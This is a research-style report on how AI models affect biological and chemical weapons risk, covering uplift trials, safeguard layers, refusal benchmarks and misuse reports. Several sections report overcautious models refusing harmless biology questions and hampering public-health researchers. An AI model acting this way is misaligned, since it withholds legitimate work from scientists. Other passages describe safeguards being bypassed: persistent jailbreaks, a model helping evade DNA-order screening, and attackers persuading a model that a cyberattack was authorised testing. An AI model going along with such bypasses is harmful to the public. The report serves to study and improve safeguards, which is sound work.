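The severity comes mainly from contagion. A contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed, so H in the risk chain can be enormous. A chemical weapon harms people who come into contact with it, so a larger attack needs more of the chemical. A chemical attack that killed 20 people would have to be 5,000 times as likely as an epidemic that killed 100,000 to cause the same expected harm.

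Security experts seem to agree with this order of priority. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 of them, and their top concern was biology that could cause a pandemic, ahead of chemical attacks (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

Chemistry still isn't safe to ignore. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway was chemical, and an attack can be terrible even if it is far smaller than an epidemic. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that most discussion of dual use over the past two decades has concerned biology and advanced AI, although chemistry may pose risks too. Developers who use biological tests as indicators for chemistry may miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry alone.

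The best-known warning about AI and chemistry came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory had invited it to a conference to discuss how people might misuse its technology. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) admit in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the company had never considered this before.

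Its software proposed new molecules and scored them, with points for useful biological activity and a penalty for predicted toxicity. The researchers turned the penalty into a reward. In less than six hours, the software produced about 40,000 molecules that met the score threshold they had chosen. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon.

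The 40,000 molecules were proposals generated on a computer. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* stresses that nobody made or tested them, so nobody knows how many would really be as toxic as predicted, or whether a chemist could make them. *Foundations of Evil*, a deeplearning.ai article, overstated the result when it said that researchers had shown how an AI system could "make chemical weapons".

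Turning a proposed structure into a usable weapon is much harder than proposing it. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes Margaret Kosal, a chemist and security scholar, as saying that making such a chemical and handling it safely takes sophisticated expertise. A novel chemical is even harder to make and handle because nobody has studied its properties.

An attacker also has little need for new molecules. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI inventing more. The software improved the choice of a chemical, which is part of planning in the risk chain, but it did not make production easier. The experiment is also weak evidence about chatbots, since professional drug designers ran specialised software they had built themselves.

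The researchers did show how easy it was to redirect a tool for finding medicines. In a later presentation, Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, recommended waiting lists and controlled online access for such tools, citing the early restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example to follow. He also asked whether the experiment should have happened at all.

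## How much do models help people do dangerous biology?

A developer has to measure uplift to apply a threshold such as "meaningful" or "significant" help. The best way is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to work with a model or with only the internet, then compare the two groups. Most such trials have asked people to write plans or answer questions. Trials in real laboratories are rare, and nearly all have been very small or very short.

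Novices with models answer far more biology questions correctly than novices without them, but in the one large laboratory trial they were no more likely to finish the work.

### The first trials

Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the American think tank RAND published an early trial in 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They asked 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, to plan biological attacks. Some used only the internet, and others also used one of two chatbots. Plans made with one chatbot scored slightly higher than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other scored slightly lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. The chatbots were public versions that refused some requests, so the trial tested their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

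OpenAI avoided that problem in its own trial the same year by using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer refusals. It recruited 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students with some training in biology. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' scores by 0.25 and 0.41. These differences were not statistically significant either.

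Neither trial ruled out that the models helped. OpenAI's trial had only about 25 people in each group, too few to detect a modest effect, and the models tested are now long out of date. In that trial, experts gained more than students on both measures, which is a reason not to assume that novices have the most to gain.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, who had never worked in a biology lab before. They had to put a gene into *E. coli* bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

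On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three without. A laboratory test confirmed that three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other group had made the right product.

With only ten people, these results are weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If it had made no difference and four of the ten had succeeded anyway, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance that at least three of the four were in the ChatGPT group. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of ChatGPT's effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but don't claim to have measured it.

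The researchers learned more from watching people work. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could speak and see through a camera. It kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 model seemed to solve this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the only large laboratory trial, run by Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025.

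All participants received four hours of training in using AI models. They were then randomly assigned to two groups, with 77 using the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 using the internet alone. The models ran without their usual classifiers. Participants received no training in laboratory methods beyond safety and had to work out which materials to use.

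The tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

| Result | With models | Internet alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
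| Completed cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The researchers had chosen completion of the three core tasks in advance as their main measure. Four people in the group with models succeeded, compared with five in the group without, so two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. The plausible range for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, which means models could have cut success by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

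Even if the models had doubled the number of people who finished, from five to ten, the result would not have been significant by the test the researchers used. The group with models would have needed about 13 successes. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19% without models and 40% with them.

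A very large effect would probably still have shown up. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reaches roughly the same conclusion, expressing "some confidence" that there was no such effect.

The researchers later combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. Small gains at each step could multiply over a long project, but the estimated gain for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 times, and the researchers again could not rule out no gain. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

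There were other signs of modest help. People with models mastered cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. With more time, some of these people might have finished the tasks.

The trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. So the five people who succeeded with only the internet showed that some novices can learn the basic skills in eight weeks without AI or a teacher, but not that they could make a dangerous virus.

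### Forecasts and wrong answers

The results surprised people who study the subject. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute paper by Hong and colleagues, reports predictions by biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, but their error was much larger for the group with models.

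The forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a larger, fivefold uplift. This fits the risk chain, in which laboratory work is only one step.

The results were poor partly because the models gave bad advice. They gave usable instructions for cell culture, but when participants had to choose pieces of DNA to assemble, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

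Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to see how much these mistakes mattered. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that many of the 56 people with models who had requested the right pieces of DNA had also requested others, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The original analysis had made it look as if most of the 56 failed because they lacked hands-on skill, since only 12 assembled the pieces correctly.

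On this count, the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is probably an overestimate, because the people who spotted the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know how the others would have done.

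They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials could show more uplift. Better advice on DNA would remove one obstacle, but participants would still have to produce the virus.

### Tests at a computer

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the most widely used written test of dangerous biology. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology experiment, and test-takers must say what went wrong or how to fix it. Hindustan Times reports that about three dozen leading experts, each taking part of the test, averaged 22%, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. According to METR (2026), in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialities.

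The experts may have known more than their 22% average suggests, because the scoring is strict. Each question comes with several statements, and a person gets credit only for identifying every correct one and no others. A fairly modest advantage on each statement can therefore produce a large gap in scores. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly three-quarters of the time. The expert's chance of getting all five right is 0.75⁵, or 24%. The chance is 59% for a model that is right nine times out of ten, and 3% for someone who guesses.

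*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could make use of this knowledge. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked through written questions for two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did coding and other long tasks, usually one each. Participants with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

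| Test | Novices, internet alone | Novices with models | Experts, internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not tested |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Overall, the study found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. That is still a large effect, and even the bottom of the range is well above the best estimate from the laboratory.

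The task in the last row is the exception. For that task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the models made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models would have helped mainly by finding the paper. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so these factors may have affected the result. Still, it suggests that the size of the uplift depends a great deal on what the comparison group has.

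The study had other weaknesses. Most of the written results came from only ten people, everyone knew which group they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

Anthropic has also tested people with more training. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a trial in which PhD-level participants wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported results from 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the internet group. The difference was statistically significant, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

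The score gives partial credit, so doubling it does not double the chance of success. A plan can get most of the steps right and still contain one mistake that ruins it. The ratio is also limited by the internet group's score. When that group scores 0.37, even perfect plans would score only 2.7 times as high. The lower ratio for Mythos Preview, about 1.7, therefore doesn't mean that it helped less than Opus 4.5, particularly as the tasks differed.

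Developers ran several of these trials themselves or had some part in them:

| Trial | Who ran it | Connection to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | OpenAI | It tested its own model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview | Anthropic | It tested its own models |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Los Alamos National Laboratory | OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT and technical help |
| Hong and colleagues | Active Site | The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it and advised on the design, but had no authority over it |
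| Zhang and colleagues | Scale AI and SecureBio, with university researchers | Scale AI sells data and testing to developers |

A developer could benefit from finding strong uplift, which makes its model look powerful, or weak uplift, which makes the model easier to release. The Active Site trial is easier to trust than developers' own trials because the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used a model.

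### From a good score to a finished experiment

A model can outscore experts on a virology test and still give a novice little help, because in the test an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice may see only that some cells have died. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often don't know what to ask next or can't tell when an answer is wrong.

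In the computer-based study, which involved no laboratory work, novices using models did worse than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, novices using models scored 25%, and experts scored 33%. People sometimes rejected good answers or accepted bad ones. When novices with models were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a mistake like this can waste several days and the materials.

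Some skills are also hard to convey in text. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells might have given the model more information than a description.

Over the eight weeks, people who had models came to think them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed models would have helped.

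Poor use of the models is only part of the explanation. People who used them more did no better at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check. Heavy users may have been struggling more to begin with, so this doesn't show that extra use didn't help. But it weakens the argument that participants would have succeeded if they had asked more questions.

### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

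Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of weapons programmes, made the classic case for this view in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that biological weapons are difficult and expensive to develop and rarely work as well as their makers hope, however much money they spend. Living organisms react to small changes in their surroundings, so the work depends on specialised knowledge held by experienced people and teams, and bad management can keep them from using it.

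If she is right, a model that explains the science does not remove the main obstacle. Peppin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They found that studies of the danger were few, often speculative and sometimes weak in method, and that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. Several of them worked at Cohere, which develops AI models. Their criticism of the studies was reasonable in 2024, but the evidence on written tasks has since become much stronger.

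A more recent version of the argument relies on the risk chain. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that if a weapon takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. A model that helps with one or two steps barely changes the overall chance of success.

This assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step. With three tries, the chance of getting through a step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven rises to 39%. An attacker may not be able to make three tries, and has to notice that a step has failed before repeating it. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can work out what went wrong. If models became good at this for people who can't describe their problem precisely, they could help with every step.

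*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, argues that inexperience offers little protection because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. This is informed opinion, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and no trial has tested it directly. The Active Site trial gives it some support, since more than half of the internet group mastered cell culture. The trial's researchers had expected that task to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it depends on sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells.

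However, only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with the equipment and materials provided. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus "is not as simple as" putting its genetic material into cells and hoping.

The two sides may also have different weapons in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied programmes to build reliable weapons, which often meant producing an agent in large quantities and keeping it stable. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic would need much less material, so the difficulty of mass production would protect us less, although the attacker would still have to make a virus that worked.

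### Newer models and trained users

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. The Active Site participants mostly used models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. The result is therefore good evidence about those models but weak evidence about current ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

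Written tests of newer models don't establish how much the models help. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (*LabBench*, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, asked what to do next, and graded the answers against what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one.

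A one-sentence hint often helped, so the agents seem to have had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when needed. A novice probably wouldn't be able to supply that hint, though an experienced scientist might. The benchmark comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and each agent tried each task only once. An agent could also lose marks for a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's. Even so, the results suggest that the strongest models still can't reliably direct laboratory work alone.

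Chat-based trials may also understate what models can do with other software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes "agentic scaffolding", software that lets a model work as an agent. Scaffolding can make a model more capable than it is in a chat, and can even get it to provide help that it would otherwise withhold.

The other large gap in the evidence concerns trained users. They can ask precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and carry out a good one, so they might get much more from a model than a novice does. OpenAI's 2024 trial and Anthropic's more recent ones are consistent with this, but they all measured written work. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a model had improved existing laboratory methods, with people doing the physical work. That showed what the model could contribute to research, but it did not compare scientists with and without a model.

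Training in biology does not always help people catch a model's mistakes. In 2025 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. None of them knew the subject. Participants with access to models did slightly worse than those without, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the models' false claims misled some participants. Trained biologists working outside their speciality may be as easily misled as novices.

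The most skilled people may also gain little because they would succeed anyway. The largest effect might then be on people between novices and experts, such as a biology graduate who has worked in a laboratory but never with viruses. This matters for developers' thresholds, which usually describe either a novice or an expert team. No published trial has tested this middle group in laboratory work.

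To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people in each of two groups, or 500 in total, which is more than three times as many as Active Site recruited. Researchers could use fewer people by choosing easier tasks, giving participants more time or recruiting people with more experience.

One of the Active Site researchers, writing for METR, noted that in-depth studies often take too long to fit into commercial release cycles. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large trials to learn exactly where models help people, then building automated tests of those points that developers could repeat for each new model.

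## Do safeguards on public models stop malicious users?

The Active Site trial tested models without their usual classifiers, but most people use models with the safeguards on. On the strictest public models, these safeguards block nearly all direct requests for dangerous biology. They also block many harmless requests, and persistent users still find ways around them. There is much less evidence on how much harm they prevent.

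### How the layers work together

Trained refusals and classifiers can stop an answer before the user sees it. Monitoring is slower, but it can detect patterns that appear only across many conversations. A developer that finds misuse can close the account, warn other AI companies and report the user to the authorities.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines | Users can find wording that gets past the training |
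| Classifiers | A second check, separate from the model | They miss some disguised requests and block some honest ones |
| Account monitoring | A view of many conversations together | It often works only after the user has received help |
| Bans | An end to the account's access | The person may open another account |
| Reports to authorities | Powers that a company lacks, such as arrest | Somebody has to identify the user, who may have broken no law |

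The protections Anthropic lists also include a rapid-response programme and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. One layer can also adjust another. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use questions from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

A second safeguard can stop dangerous requests that the first one misses, but the benefit depends on how often both fail on the same requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's training lets through one dangerous request in 10 and a classifier misses one in 20. If the two fail independently, one request in 200 gets past both. But wording that gets past the training may also get past the classifier. In the worst case, the training stops none of the requests that the classifier misses, and one in 20 still gets through.

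Monitoring and bans matter most against people who keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5% until the person opens a new account.

Persistent users can get past the safeguards on public models. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no developer can completely protect a model from a sufficiently persistent user. The answers were described as "potentially dangerous", but it is unclear whether a novice could have used them.

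### Why most blocked users are innocent

Malicious requests are so rare that most of the people blocked by even a very accurate classifier will be scientists and students. Suppose 10 million people each ask a model one biology question in a day, and ten of the questions are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block about ten attackers and 100,000 innocent people.

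| Share of innocent users wrongly blocked | Innocent users blocked per day | Attackers blocked per day | Innocent users blocked per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9.9 | About 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | About 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9.9 | About 100 |
| One in a million | 10 | 9.9 | About 1 |

The classifier already catches nearly all attackers, so catching the rest would hardly change the ratio, and only a lower rate of wrong blocks would improve it.

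Even 10,000 wrong blocks for each attacker blocked could be worth accepting. If each wrong block costs a scientist $5 worth of time, the total is $500,000 a day, or about $50,000 for each attacker blocked. That is worthwhile if one blocked attacker in 10,000 would otherwise have caused a $5 billion loss, because blocking an attacker would then prevent an average loss of $500,000.

Banning a user requires much stronger evidence than blocking a request. In this example, a scientist who asks 500 questions a year would set off the classifier about five times, which is the number of attempts after which the account was closed in the earlier example. Automatic bans would therefore remove many of the model's best customers, so a developer needs human reviewers or better evidence to tell a virologist who uses the model often from an attacker.

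A developer can also reduce the harm of wrongly blocking a question by having a weaker model answer it. Anthropic does this when classifiers flag a question to Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the weaker model answered roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 before its launch. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 itself declined nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

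### Scientists' complaints

Safeguards wrongly block some biology users more than others. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's restrictions to let it answer more everyday questions about health and education. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

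Some refusals are hard to defend on any view of the risk. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus refused to discuss the structure of DNA or explain the term "k-mer" (a short piece of genetic sequence), but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses in the same week.

In September the researcher and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked six models a question about a method for preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. The method breaks open human cells so that the microbes are easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. This is a fair example of the refusals that annoy scientists, though it was a single question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers.

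A refusal can do more serious harm in an emergency. Digital Trends, again relying on the Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the CDC, the American public-health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives were reluctant to make their models refuse many biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the models.

### BioTIER and its repeated runs

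*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from SecureBio, measures both kinds of error. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand and sorted them into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
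| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including harmless questions close to dangerous topics | Everyone |

A model intended for the general public should therefore refuse 398 of the prompts and answer 144. The researchers gave the prompts to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. The share of dangerous prompts that models refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

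The strictest models also wrongly refused the most harmless questions, mainly ones close to dangerous topics. But a developer can sometimes make a model refuse more dangerous prompts without making it refuse more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the harmless ones hardly changed. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% in the same period.

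Even the four strictest models had a gap on one theme, which Marshall and colleagues withhold for safety reasons. That theme accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous prompts that each of the four wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two large changes in the October and early November runs.

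| Model and date | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97–99% |

Opus 5.5 went from answering about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts to about 82 in a week, and still refused nearly all the dangerous ones. Many of its earlier refusals had therefore added little or no safety, at least against direct questions. Grok 4.7 became less safe by this measure and only slightly more useful.

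In both cases SecureBio traced the change to blocks by the system around the model. A safeguard can therefore get stricter or looser while the model keeps the same name, so the results a developer publishes at launch may soon be out of date.

Opus 5.5's November score means it still refused more than four in ten harmless prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduced the test, called wrong refusals a "minority failure mode" and put the worst model's score at about 75%. That description still fits most models, but not Opus 5.5, which is one of the strongest.

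At the other extreme, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. This difference fits what the Journal reported about the two companies' priorities.

BioTIER uses single, direct questions in English, so it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks or long conversations. It counts an answer as a failure to refuse even if the answer is wrong or useless, so Marshall and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on the information users could get. They also point out that one company's strictness offers incomplete protection, because a user can take a refused question to a more permissive model.

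### Testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release

Strong safeguards around a model can hide a fault in the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of the model on 26 October, three weeks before release. One version had refusal training but had its biological classifiers switched off, another had neither, and others had the full safeguards that the public would get.

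With the classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average and roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge, so SecureBio saw no clear increase in ability. These scores exclude questions the model refused and measure what it could do, which may be far more than an ordinary user could get from it.

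SecureBio also tested whether the model, working as an agent, could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The version with only its classifiers removed refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and continued helping, but SecureBio warned that the same help might also work for a harmful sequence.

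SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The updated model refused every request in the test with its classifiers off. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

Someone who tested only the finished product would have missed the fault, because the classifiers blocked everything. The fault would have mattered if a user had got past the classifiers or OpenAI had switched them off for approved users.

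The correction is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release, but weaker evidence that the underlying problem was fixed. OpenAI knew which behaviour SecureBio had criticised, and a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without becoming more likely to refuse related ones. A perfect score on a fixed set of requests also doesn't rule out a new jailbreak.

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of its assessments, but the payment does not depend on the results, and SecureBio chooses its own methods.

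### The misuse that Anthropic found

Tests use invented requests, so they can't show who actually tries to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes real users. It includes five cases in biology:

| Subject of the research | What Claude helped with | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing research documents | Blocked the original grant application, but not the later editing |
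| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning experiments, analysing data and editing, over several weeks | Confined the user to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafting a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work, which aimed to weaken the virus |
| Venoms that might lead to painkillers and other medicines | Building a collection of molecules and a system for improving them | Largely let the work proceed |
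| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Design work and progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Some signs were still worrying. The chikungunya work was meant for a military institute, and the researcher redesigning toxins asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Users also concealed who or where they were, but scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve would have to do that to use Claude even for harmless research.

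Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

News coverage made the cases sound more definite. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* described them as "potential plots", though it also explained that Anthropic could not tell legitimate research from malicious research and had chosen to be cautious. Gounder (2026), a physician, said in *Anthropic report* that the company had blocked "five concerning chats", but much of the work went ahead before Anthropic closed the accounts. Gounder's stronger point was that the law did not require Anthropic to block anything.

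These users also differed from the novices described in most developers' policies. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, so it is unsurprising that they let trained scientists study new molecules. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can both allow all beneficial work and prevent all harm, because classifiers can't reliably detect a scientist's intent.

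Malicious intent is much clearer in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded a few times. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in for the main decisions. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts, and told the victims and the authorities.

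Monitoring probably limited that campaign, but it didn't prevent the first break-ins. Claude's trained refusals also failed, because the group persuaded it that the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic reported in September that criminals and lone individuals have since adopted the same methods.

Checking customers' identities would not have stopped every attacker. One spent roughly three weeks using an access key stolen from a legitimate customer.

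### What misuse reports leave out

These reports are good evidence that people try to misuse models and that developers sometimes catch them, but they can't show how often misuse goes undetected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed.

A rise in bans can reflect more misuse or better detection. Suppose 200 people misuse a model one year, and the developer catches and bans 10% of them, or 20 people. The next year only 100 people misuse it, but better monitoring catches 40%. Bans double to 40 even though half as many people misused the model.

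A developer could estimate how much misuse its monitoring misses by hiring people to imitate attackers without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught 60 of 100 testers and also found 30 real cases, the developer could estimate that there were about 50 real cases in total. The estimate would be too low if real attackers hid better than the testers did.

Deterrence is largely unobservable because people who give up before they start leave no trace. The bird-flu case offers some indirect evidence of how users respond to a block. The researcher kept working with Claude but used weaker models, which Anthropic estimates provided mostly clerical help. The safeguards made the help less useful but did not end the research.

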